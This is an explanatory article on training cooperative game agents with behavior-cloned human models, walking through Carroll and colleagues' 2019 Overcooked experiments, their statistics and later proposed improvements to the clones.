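# Behavior-cloned human models as training partners for AI that works with people

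## Why an agent trained with copies of itself can fail with people

A behavior-cloned human model is a neural network that imitates recorded human play. Researchers use such models as practice partners for AI that will cooperate with people. They first record people playing a cooperative game together, logging what each player did in each situation. They then train a network to predict those choices, and a second AI system, the agent, plays the game repeatedly with the network in the person's place. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made the case for this method using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Agents that had practiced with the imitation did better with real people, overall, than agents that had practiced with themselves. Since 2021, other researchers have disputed whether such training needs human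 recordings at all.

An agent can master a cooperative game with a copy of itself and then do badly with a person, even one who plays well. Training with behavior-cloned human models is a response to this failure.

### Policies, partners and returns

A policy assigns a probability to each action a player could take in a given state of the game. Reward is a number the player receives at each step. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs a policy many times and shifts the policy's probabilities toward the actions that led to more reward.

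Most of the experiments use games with two players and one reward that both receive, which game theorists call common-payoff games. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define such a game by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both players' actions), a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon $H$, which fixes how long the game lasts. It is a Markov game because the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions, and not on anything earlier. If one player follows policy $\pi$ and the other follows $\mu$, their return is the total reward they can expect:

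$$S(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a_t^{\pi},a_t^{\mu})\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything random: the start, the transitions and both players' choices.

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, so the training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes $S(\pi,\pi)$. The ideal policy for working with a human partner whose policy is $\mu$ is instead a best response, which maximizes $S(\pi,\mu)$ with $\mu$ held fixed. Because the self-play objective includes no human policy, self-play produces a good partner for people only insofar as people act like the agent or the task hardly depends on the partner.

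Researchers can test for this problem without recruiting people. In cross-play, they train two agents separately by the same method, from different random starting points, and then pair them. If the self-play score $S(\pi_1,\pi_1)$ is high and the cross-play score $S(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is low, each agent has learned something that works only with itself. A high cross-play score is limited evidence that the agents will work well with people, because two agents trained by the same method can share habits that no person has. The wider goal is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first.

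### When a partner's mistake helps and when it hurts

Agents trained by self-play had beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games, although they had never played against a human in training either. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

One tree is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the agent gains, the person loses. If the agent goes right, it gets 3 when the person replies left and 7 when the person replies right. The person's best reply is left, so the agent is guaranteed at least 3, which is more than it could guarantee by going left. If the person replies right by mistake, the agent's wrong prediction does it no harm, because it gets 7 instead of 3.

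In the other tree, both players always get the same payoff. The agent goes left because both get 8 if the person then goes right. If the person goes left instead, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The zero-sum result holds more generally. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) points out that self-play that converges has found an equilibrium, and that in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium policy maximizes the player's worst case. A fully converged agent is therefore guaranteed a minimum expected score against any opponent. In a common-payoff game, an equilibrium policy has no such guarantee. It earns the equilibrium payoff, 8 here, if the partner plays the matching policy, but otherwise the return can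 be anything.

By 2019 there was some evidence that agents trained with copies of themselves could work well with people, since mixed teams of humans and AI agents had done well in the team games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues answer that those teams may have won through the agents' individual skill rather than through coordination. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Conventions

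Coordination can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents who meet head-on and have to get past each other. One can go left and the other right, or the reverse. Either solution works, but mixing them causes a collision. Each solution is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that works only if both partners follow it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarizes his 1969 account of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives.

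An agent trained by self-play settles on an arbitrary convention and then acts as if every partner shares it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. Strangers can only guess, so their expected score is 0.1. A self-play agent and its copy learn to choose the same lever and earn 1 point every time. But agents from separate training runs may have settled on different levers, so when paired they do no better on average than strangers.

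Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that a match on it scores 0.9 instead of 1. Two strangers do best by choosing this lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Choosing it scores 0.9, while guessing among the other nine scores about 0.11 on average. An agent trained by self-play to maximize the team's score learns to avoid it, because the agent and its copy can match on another lever and score 1. More training doesn't make the agent better with strangers here, because the objective favors a lever that strangers can't single out.

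The same thing happens in more complex games. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained ten agents at a time to drive around a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from a left-driving group earned less when they placed it among nine right-drivers, and vice versa. In another of their games, a speaker must name one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. In the card game Hanabi, agents that trained together have used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable.

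Besides clashing conventions, limited experience can explain why an agent fails with new partners. Two copies of an agent visit only the states that their own habits lead to, and a person soon steers the game into states where the policy has had little or no training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures in Overcooked largely to this poor coverage of states rather than to subtler problems of coordination. An agent that fails because it does not know which convention people follow needs information about people, but if it has simply seen too few situations, almost any source of variety might be enough, and recordings of humans are an expensive source.

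### Two cooks and two pots

In a hypothetical example, two cooks share a kitchen with a top pot and a bottom pot. They earn 10 if both use the top pot, 8 if both use the bottom pot, and nothing if they use different pots.

| | Person uses top | Person uses bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses top | 10 | 0 |
| Agent uses bottom | 0 | 8 |

Using the top pot together and using the bottom pot together are both conventions, because a cook who switches alone gets 0. Suppose self-play found the better convention, which is the top pot. The agent then always goes to the top pot and earns 10 when paired with its copy.

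Now the agent meets a person who uses the top pot 40% of the time. Always choosing top earns $0.4\times10+0.6\times0=4$ on average. If the agent has to commit to one pot without seeing the person's choice, its best response is the bottom pot, which earns $0.4\times0+0.6\times8=4.8$. To work this out, the agent only needs to know that the person chooses the top pot less than 4/9 of the time, the point at which the two pots have the same expected reward. If the agent can see the person's choice and follow it, it earns $0.4\times10+0.6\times8=8.8$.

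The agent causes most of the drop from 10 to 4. The person often picks the bottom pot, which is the poorer one, so no agent could earn more than 8.8 with this person. That accounts for 1.2 of the 6 lost points. The other 4.8 are lost because the agent does not follow the person's choice.

An agent trained in self-play might well observe its partner's position and still not learn to follow its partner. Once its copy has settled on the top pot, following the partner and always going to the top pot produce the same behavior and reward, so training doesn't favor either. With a partner that sometimes uses the bottom pot, the two strategies produce different behavior and can earn different rewards. Carroll and colleagues saw something close to this in one of their kitchens, where self-play agents used only the top pot while people used both, and the agent waited at one pot while the person filled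 the other.

The example leaves out that people adapt. Someone who finds the agent at the top pot every time may start going there too, and the pair's result would rise back toward 10.

### Learning a partner from recordings

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to get a partner that uses both pots as often as people do. It is supervised learning of a policy from a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded pairs, each made up of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that a person took in it. When the actions form a short list, this is an ordinary classification problem. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss:

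$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the action the person took, and it grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. In the two-pot kitchen, a network that gives the top pot probability $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.4\ln q-0.6\ln(1-q)$. The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when $q=0.4$, the true frequency with which the person chooses the top pot. A network that predicts the person will act almost exactly like the self-play agent, with $q=0.99$, has a loss of about 2.77.

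The cloned human serves as a model of the partner and would make a mediocre agent itself. If two cooks each pick the top pot 40% of the time without looking at each other, they earn an average of $0.16\times10+0.36\times8=4.48$, less than the 4.8 they would earn if one of them always went to the bottom pot. The gain comes from the next step, reinforcement learning with the clone as partner. The algorithm treats the clone's choices as part of the environment, like the soup's cooking time, and searches for a best response to them. If the agent can see which pot the clone has chosen, the best response is to choose the same one.

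### Earlier ways to plan around people

Roboticists had been modeling imperfect partners for years, and *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes several of these models. In the simplest, the robot plans as if the person were a perfect collaborator, then replans whenever the person does something else. In an online study, 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each target the person reached than when it kept its original plan. Another model assumes a short-sighted person, so a robot handing over a mug holds it so that the person's most comfortable grasp is also a good one for putting the mug down. For driving, where people have their own goals, Dragan's group modeled the human driver as choosing the best response to the car's plan.

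Lerer and Peysakhovich used recordings to guide self-play instead. Their method trains the agent on the usual reinforcement learning objective plus a bonus, $\lambda\sum\log\pi(a\mid s)$, for agreeing with a few recorded actions. Apart from scale, this bonus is the behavior-cloning objective. In the traffic game, 20 recorded actions, two per driver, were enough to put a newcomer on the same side of the road as everyone else, though cloning alone could not produce a good driver from so little data. The method needs so little data because it assumes that the group already plays some equilibrium, so the data only have to show which one. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption because people make mistakes and may not be playing an equilibrium. They use imitation only to build the partner, and they train the agent with reinforcement learning alone.

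### Overcooked and its five kitchens

In the commercial game Overcooked, players run a kitchen together against the clock. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two cooks move around a grid where the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20. At every timestep, a player moves up, down, left or right, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them, such as by putting an onion on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out. A test game lasts 400 timesteps, and a return of 200 means the pair served ten soups.

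Researchers still use the five original layouts as the standard test, and each makes a different demand on the pair:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily bump into each other, so the difficulty lies in moment-to-moment movement.
- Asymmetric Advantages places one cook better for filling pots and the other better for delivering soup. The test is whether each takes the job that suits their position.
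- In Coordination Ring the cooks travel between opposite corners of a loop. They need to agree on a direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, or they meet head-on.
- Forced Coordination removes the collisions, but neither cook can serve a soup alone, and the pair has to work out a joint plan.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is not obvious at first, which is to pass onions across the counter to the pot instead of carrying them around.

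Asymmetric Advantages also shows how an agent can fail by expecting too much competence from its partner. Suppose a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The person could add the onion quickly, and the agent is better placed to deliver the soup, but the person heads for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner is efficient keeps walking toward its own dish dispenser, so nobody adds the onion.

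## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: training against a cloned human

To train an agent for the way people cook, Carroll and colleagues started with 76 usable recordings of pairs of people playing across the five kitchens. From these they made two clones for each kitchen. They used one as the agent's training partner and held back the other as a human proxy, which takes the place of real people in tests. After testing the agents with the proxy, they ran a study with 60 people.

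### Cloning the players

The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and played through a web page. Each recorded game ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of a test game. Carroll's group discarded games that stopped early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. In Cramped Room, for example, the cutoff was 220 points, or 11 soups. This left between 12 and 17 games per kitchen.

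Because of the filter, the clones imitate people who understood the task and were trying to do it, which was not true of everyone in the later user study.

The remaining games contained about 18,000 timesteps per kitchen. The researchers randomly split the games in half, one half for each clone. Each timestep contains two people's choices, so they then separated every game into two single-player records. After they set aside 15% of the records to check the fit, each clone had about 15,000 training examples. The reinforcement learning agents in the same study played for millions of timesteps.

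With so few examples, a network that had to learn from a raw map what matters in a kitchen would probably generalize badly, so the researchers described each state to the clone with 64 hand-designed numbers. Most of these give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving area, and the nearest pot in each condition (empty, one onion, two onions, cooking, ready). The rest record the player's own position and direction, and whether there is an empty counter alongside. The network was small, with two layers of 64 units and fewer than 9,000 adjustable parameters. It outputs a probability for each of the six actions.

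They also tried a more elaborate technique, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the imitator against a second network that learns to distinguish the imitator's play from human play. Behavior cloning produced better human models in preliminary experiments, so they used it.

The clones sometimes got stuck repeating the same action indefinitely, for instance when two of them walked into each other. This can happen when a policy depends only on the current state, because an action that changes nothing leaves the probabilities of the next action unchanged too. A person would soon try something else. Carroll and his coauthors added a rule by hand that makes a clone take a random action after it has stayed in the same position for three timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule changed little else about how the clones played.

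For each kitchen, the researchers trained five versions of both the training clone and the proxy, which stood in for real people, from different random starting points. They then chose one of each by hand. They looked for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates and they wanted the same gap between the two. The choice is reasonable, but it means the simulation results for each kitchen depend on a single pair of clones.

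The clones' quality varied by kitchen. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average pair of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse.

### Making the clone part of the kitchen

The next step was to build the clone into the game. At each timestep the agent picks an action, the program draws an action from the clone's probabilities, and the kitchen changes in response to both. For the agent this amounts to a one-player game with the transition probabilities

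$$T_{\text{clone}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{clone}}(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ runs over the six actions available to the clone, and $T$ stands for the rules of the original two-player game. The clone's network stays fixed, so these probabilities don't change during training, whereas in self-play every update to the agent also updates its partner. With the clone treated as part of the game, an ordinary one-player algorithm can search for a best response to it.

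The agent learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method from 2017 that alternates between playing and updating the agent's network. In each round of training with the clone, the agent played 12,000 timesteps, the equivalent of 30 test games. For each action the agent took, PPO estimated an advantage $A$, which is how much better the game went afterwards than it usually goes from that state. It then adjusted the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

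These estimates are noisy, and one large adjustment can ruin a policy that was working. PPO therefore removes the incentive for large changes within a round. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. In this experiment $\epsilon$ was 0.05. Suppose that the old policy interacted with a pot 20% of the time in some state, and that this turned out well. Raising the probability to 21% improves the objective, but raising it further in the same round gains nothing.

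The agent had a fuller view of the game than the clone did. Its network received the whole kitchen as a stack of 20 grids instead of the 64 features. Each grid marked one kind of information, such as the player's position or the objects on the counters. With millions of timesteps to learn from, the agent could find the useful patterns on its own. A delivery requires a long chain of correct moves, which an untrained agent almost never completes by accident, so Carroll's group added early rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and picking up a finished soup. These extra rewards shrank to zero as training went on, leaving only the reward for deliveries.

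### Why training began with self-play

Training agents with the clone from the first game onward failed on most layouts. The agents let the clone collect the reward and never became good players. They had settled in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would earn much more.

The shared reward makes this easy to fall into. If the clone serves five soups in a game by itself, both players receive 100, even if the agent does nothing. Early in training, an agent that wanders around the kitchen gets in the clone's way and lowers the score, so the easiest improvement is to stand aside. To earn more, the agent would have to fill pots, collect dishes and deliver soups in the right order while the clone is doing the same, and clumsy attempts may lose more soups than they add. An agent trained with a copy of itself can't rely on its partner this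 way, because standing aside earns nothing when neither player can cook.

The remedy was to teach the agent to cook before pairing it with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with a copy of itself for the first 500,000 timesteps. The share of games with the clone then rose linearly, reaching 100% at 3 million timesteps. In Asymmetric Advantages, the changeover ran from 1 million to 7 million timesteps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase because neither cook can serve a soup alone there, so an agent that leaves the work to the clone gets no reward.

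On four of the five layouts, the clone-trained agent started out as a self-play agent, so its later games with the clone had to undo any conventions it had learned with its copy. Even after this training, the agent still left most of the hard work to its partner when it started from one of the two positions in the Asymmetric Advantages layout.

### Scores with the human proxy

The simulation compared five kinds of agent, each playing with the proxy:

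| Agent | How it learned | Partner in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | PPO | A copy of itself |
| Population-based training | PPO | The other agents in a group of three |
| Imitation | Behavior cloning | None |
| Clone-trained | PPO | Mostly a copy at first, then the training clone |
| Gold standard | PPO | Mostly a copy at first, then the proxy itself |

In population-based training, the three agents train in every possible pairing. The program then replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best and randomly changes some of the copy's training settings, such as the learning rate. Carroll and his coauthors included this method because an agent that has to work with several partners might also work better with people.

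The imitation agent is the training clone itself, put in the agent's place. Its score shows how well an agent can do by acting like a person, without trying to maximize the score. The gold standard agent is trained with the same model it is tested with. No real agent could have this advantage with people, but the gold standard's score estimates the best that any agent could do with this partner. In the two-pot kitchen, this score corresponds to the 8.8.

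Each agent played 100 games of 400 timesteps, and the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning five times from different random starts. They plotted the scores without printing the numbers, but the ranking is clear. The self-play and population-trained agents did extremely well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy, where they had trouble matching the imitation agent. The clone-trained agent did better with the proxy than both and came closer to the gold standard. The imitation agent tended to score between those two agents and the clone-trained one.

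Comparison with the gold standard separates two reasons for the self-play agent's poor score with the proxy. The gold standard scored lower with the proxy than self-play agents scored with each other, because the proxy is a weaker cook and holds any partner back. This explains part of the self-play agent's drop. But the self-play agent also scored far below the gold standard with the same proxy, and the proxy's weakness can't explain that gap.

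In Asymmetric Advantages, with the cooks in one of the two arrangements, the clone-trained agent and the human proxy together outscored a pair of self-play agents. Carroll's group took this as a sign that the human's role is hard to learn by reinforcement learning. The score of two self-play agents is therefore not always an upper limit on what a mixed team can score.

This result applies to people only to the extent that the proxy resembles them. The proxy and the training clone were built from the same pool of players, with the same 64 features, small network and rule for getting unstuck, so they probably share mistakes that people don't make. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the agent has a fairly accurate model of its partner, and the clone-trained agent is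 more likely to do well in it than outside the laboratory.

### Planning instead of learning

The researchers also tested the same question without reinforcement learning by building two planners, programs that search ahead through possible moves. A planner needs no practice games, so it can't fail because it has had too little experience of some situation. Planning took so much computation that they could run the planners on only two of the layouts. They also planned games of 100 timesteps instead of 400 and multiplied the scores by four.

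The first planner plans for both cooks as if it controlled them. It computes the shortest joint movements in advance, then uses A* search to find a nearly optimal schedule of tasks, such as fetching an onion or serving a dish, up to three deliveries ahead. After each timestep, it replans based on what the partner actually did. This is the same approach used in the robots that assumed a perfect collaborator and replanned when the person did something else. Two such planners together scored higher than two self-play agents. Paired with the proxy, the planner scored far below the gold standard, which here is a planner with an exact model of the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the planner assumed its partner always moves optimally, while the proxy moves much more slowly.

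The second planner takes the partner's policy as given and searches for the best reply to it. When Carroll's group gave it the proxy's own policy, it did well with the proxy. When they gave it the training clone's policy and then tested it with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward.

The loops occur because the researchers made the clone and the proxy deterministic to keep the search manageable, so each always took its most probable action. If the planner and the proxy meet in a narrow passage, for example, the clone may predict that the partner will step aside, so the planner waits. If the proxy's most probable action is also to wait, nothing changes, so the planner makes the same prediction at the next timestep and both wait again. If the proxy had even a 10% chance of moving at each timestep, the deadlock would usually end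 within a few dozen timesteps.

The planning results therefore support part of the case for human models. Wrong expectations about a partner are enough to ruin a team's score, even when the agent can compute a sensible plan for any state, and correct expectations raise it again. But the approximate model, the only kind available for a real person, did not help the planner. The PPO agent trained with the clone's random choices left in, so it practiced with a partner that didn't always take the most likely action. That may be why an imperfect clone was good enough for PPO but not for the planner.

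### The study with 60 people

For the user study, Carroll's group recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, either self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. This between-subjects design prevented people from carrying habits learned with one agent into games with another.

The clone-trained agent scored higher with people than either of the other agents in three of the kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. The researchers tested the overall difference with an analysis of variance that accounted for the layout and which cook the person controlled. This test compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. It gave $F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$, so differences this large would be rare if the three agents were equally good. In pairwise comparisons, corrected for multiple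 testing, the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent ($p=.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p<.01$).

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. The number 224 is far larger than the number of participants, which means that the analysis counted each game as a separate observation. One person's five games are not independent, because a skilled or careless player affects all of them. If the groups were equal, only 20 people played with each agent. An analysis that counted people instead of games would probably have given larger p-values.

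The test also concerns the average over all kitchens, so it provides little evidence about any one of them. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly apart in only two of the kitchens (NeurIPS, 2019). Another reviewer asked whether people had always played the layouts in the same order during data collection, since practice could then affect the comparison between layouts. They had, and the user study used the same order. All three groups followed that order, so it can't explain why one agent did better than another, but it does make the differences between kitchens harder to interpret. By the last kitchen, people had played four games with their agent and may have learned to work around its habits.

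The simulation and the user study also used slightly different agents. After both experiments, Carroll's group found better training settings and reran the simulation but not the user study, so the published simulation scores come from somewhat better-tuned agents.

### The 41 removed games

Before the analysis, the researchers looked through the recordings and removed games that had ended early or in which the person did nothing. They also found many games in which the person made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that these participants, knowing their partner was an AI, were testing where it would break. In all, the researchers removed 15 games with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent.

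Removing such games is defensible, because a person who is trying to block the agent reveals little about cooperation. But the researchers chose which games to remove after seeing how people played, and the agent may have influenced that play. Someone who starts out willing to cooperate may give up on an agent that won't adapt and start toying with it. A similar number of games was removed for each of the three agents, so there is no obvious sign that the removals favored one of them.

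When Carroll's group put the uncooperative games back, the clone-trained agent still did significantly better than the population-trained one ($p<.01$), but its advantage over self-play fell just short of the usual .05 threshold ($p=.06$). The overall test gave $F(2,250)=4.10$, which the paper lists as $p<.01$ but which corresponds to a p of about .018. The degrees of freedom also rise by 26 instead of the expected 41, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither point reverses the finding, but the comparison with self-play, which matters most for the argument, reaches significance only when the people who wouldn't cooperate are left out.

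### Why the advantage was smaller with people

The clone-trained agent's lead over the others was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and his coauthors guess that this is because people adapt and the proxy doesn't. A person who works out what a self-play agent will do can adjust to it. This mostly helps the self-play agents, because their behavior is the most peculiar.

The authors speculate that the differences between kitchens come from how well the clone modeled people and how well the reinforcement learning worked. In Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was a good model and the reinforcement learning went well. There the clone-trained agent and a person did better than two people playing together. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model, so the agent had trained with a partner unlike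 real people. This explanation fits the results, but it would be hard to test with only five kitchens. It also suggests that the method depends heavily on the quality of the clone. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which proposes a way to improve clones, reports that agents trained with plain clones did even worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated humans.

The study also never paired people with the imitation agent. Carroll and his coauthors use the comparison with human pairs to argue that the clone-trained agent would have beaten it in any kitchen where a person did better with the clone-trained agent than with another person, because an imitator rarely outperforms the people it copies. This is a fair inference for those kitchens, but the question remains open for the others. In a kitchen with a reasonable clone and a weak reinforcement learning result, plain imitation might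 have been just as good.

The researchers also checked which models came closest to real behavior. For each state in the games between people and agents, they scored each model on the probability it gave the person's action, using the same cross-entropy loss that the clones minimize in training. The training clone and the proxy predicted people reasonably well, but the self-play and population-trained policies did badly. The researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which caps the loss on any one action at about 6.9. The cap helped the self-play policies most, because they were most often certain and wrong, so the real gap was larger than the reported one.

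This fits the explanation that wrong expectations caused the problem, since the clone-trained agent had trained with a partner much more like the people it met. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that robotics researchers had known for years that assuming an optimal human is a mistake. Those researchers often assumed a noisily optimal person instead, who usually picks good actions and occasionally picks a bad one at random. A clone can represent mistakes that people make regularly, which this model can't. If people tend to fetch a dish too early, the noisily optimal model counts each occasion as a random error, while an agent trained with a clone can learn to expect it and fill the pot itself.

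### How the agents behaved

The scores don't show what the clone-trained agent did differently. Carroll and colleagues describe several patterns they noticed with both the proxy and real people, but they label these observations as speculative.

In Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agents kept to the top pot, the clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents differed in when they gave way to people. For any particular part of the task, the self-play and population-trained agents relied on everyone moving in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. People have no fixed preference. When a person came the other way, the two collided, and the agent kept trying to move forward until the person backed off. The clone-trained agent sometimes led and sometimes followed. It kept to the shorter route when carrying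 a dish to a finished soup, even with a person in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever route the person left free.

People also made adjustments, some of them small. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always delivered soup by going right, then down, then interacting with the serving area. Going down first would have taken one extra action, but they never did so, even when a person standing in the top right corner blocked their way. The team's score recovered only because people noticed this after a while and stopped standing there.

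A clone-trained agent can't make use of this ability in people. The clone's policy never changes during a game, so the agent has no experience of a partner who learns and gets no reward for helping one learn. An agent trained with adaptive partners might, for example, stick to a consistent route so that a person could pick it up quickly.

### Human data or just more variety?

Carroll and colleagues give another possible explanation for the results. A clone plays less predictably than a self-play agent. It hesitates, wanders and makes mistakes, which leads the game into states that two self-play agents would never reach. The clone-trained agent may have done better with people because it had practiced in more states, not because the clone resembled a person. If so, an equally random partner built without human data would have worked just as well.

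They think this is unlikely for two reasons. The population-trained agents had the same trouble with people, even though population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust than self-play does. The planner that expected an optimal partner also did badly, even though the planners can handle any state.

The first reason is weak because the population had only three agents, all with the same network design. They trained with one another throughout, and the program regularly replaced the worst with a modified copy of the best. They may well have ended up sharing a convention, in which case the population offered little more variety than a single agent. Its failure shows that this version of population training was not enough, but it doesn't show how a more varied population would do.

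The second reason is better. The planner's failure shows that wrong expectations can hurt an agent even when lack of experience can't. But the PPO agents could have suffered from both, so that failure doesn't show that wrong expectations were their main problem. The planner with the training clone might have shown whether they were, since it had human data and didn't need practice, but the loops made that test inconclusive.

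The observed behavior doesn't show which explanation is right either. In the two-pot kitchen, an agent that can see its partner's choice could learn to follow it by training with any partner that sometimes uses each pot. It would need to know how often people choose each pot only if it had to choose first. Using both pots and yielding to a person's choice of route look like responses to what the agent could see, so variety in a partner's behavior might have been enough to teach them. The clearest evidence for the value of human data would be an agent that correctly anticipates something peculiar to people, and the reported examples don't include one.

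A direct test would have added another training partner, as erratic as the clone but made without recordings, such as a self-play agent that sometimes takes random actions. Carroll's group did not run this comparison. They concede that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. Each of their agents trained on only one layout, and they suggest training a single agent to play in arbitrary kitchens. That agent could not rely on a habit like always using the top pot, and self-play might then push it toward general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. Other researchers later ran experiments of this kind without human recordings.

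## Weaknesses of the cloned human and ways to repair it

Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a very simple human model, reasoning that if a crude clone helped, a better one would help more. The crude clone has three weaknesses: it can behave strangely in situations its recordings don't cover, it merges many players into one, and, unlike people, it never learns about its partner. Researchers have tried a different repair for each weakness, but have tested most of the repairs only with artificial partners.

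### Where the recordings run out

A clone learns from recordings of people playing together, and it predicts people's actions fairly well in the situations those recordings contain. But it sometimes picks an action that no person would pick, which can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where its next choice is likely to be worse. If a clone has a 1% chance of picking such an action at each timestep, its chance of finishing a 400-timestep game without doing so is about 2%. This problem is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a model learned from and the ones it encounters.

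In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) put clones in unusual kitchen situations, such as one where a finished soup had been left on a counter, and checked whether each clone did what any sensible cook would do. The clones passed 21% of these tests. A planner that the researchers wrote by hand, with settings fitted to human play, passed 81%.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. Let $\mu$ be the person's policy. The score an agent gets with the clone is the score it would get with the person plus an error:

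$$S(\pi,\pi_{\text{clone}})=S(\pi,\mu)+e(\pi)$$

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the left side. The agent can increase it by cooperating better, which raises the first term on the right, or by playing in a way that makes the clone an unrealistically good partner, which raises the second. Suppose that when the agent blocks a doorway, the clone turns around and fetches an onion. If this raises the score, the agent will learn to block the doorway, although a real person would stand there waiting to get past. The error can be large only where the clone and the person behave differently, so training pushes the agent toward situations that people rarely get into, and the agent has millions of timesteps in which to find them.

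Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those recordings, and repeating the process. The clone would then learn what people do in the situations the agent creates. They didn't test this, and every repetition needs more human play.

### Starting the clone from competent play

A network normally starts training with random weights, so an untrained clone acts more or less at random. *Optimal Behavior Prior* proposes starting from the weights of a competent self-play agent instead. This assumes that people, despite their mistakes, play closer to optimally than to randomly. A clone that starts this way already puts onions in pots, so it only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from a good player.

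The starting point matters because the data are scarce. The researchers stop training when the clone's predictions on held-out data begin to get worse, which happens before the weights have moved very far. The effect is roughly that of adding a penalty to the cloning loss $L(\theta)$ for moving away from the self-play weights $\theta_{\text{SP}}$:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{SP}}\rVert^2$$

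In situations that the recordings don't cover, the clone should therefore tend to play like a competent cook. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train one agent by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens. The researchers drew theirs from about $10^{13}$ possible layouts, and the agent practiced in roughly 1.5 million of them.
2. Copy the agent's weights into the clone, which must have the same network structure.
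3. Continue training on the recordings by behavior cloning. In one version, only the last layer of the network can change and the rest stays frozen.
4. Train the final agent by reinforcement learning with the finished clone as its partner, again in many kitchens.

The recordings covered 32,000 timesteps across 40 kitchens, or 800 per kitchen. Knott's group had used about 24,000 to clone people in a single kitchen. In both the recordings and the tests, a program took the place of people. It picks the easiest next task and heads for it efficiently, but stands still about half the time. The researchers based that rate on recordings of real people, who waited in 40% to 65% of timesteps because the game runs faster than they can react.

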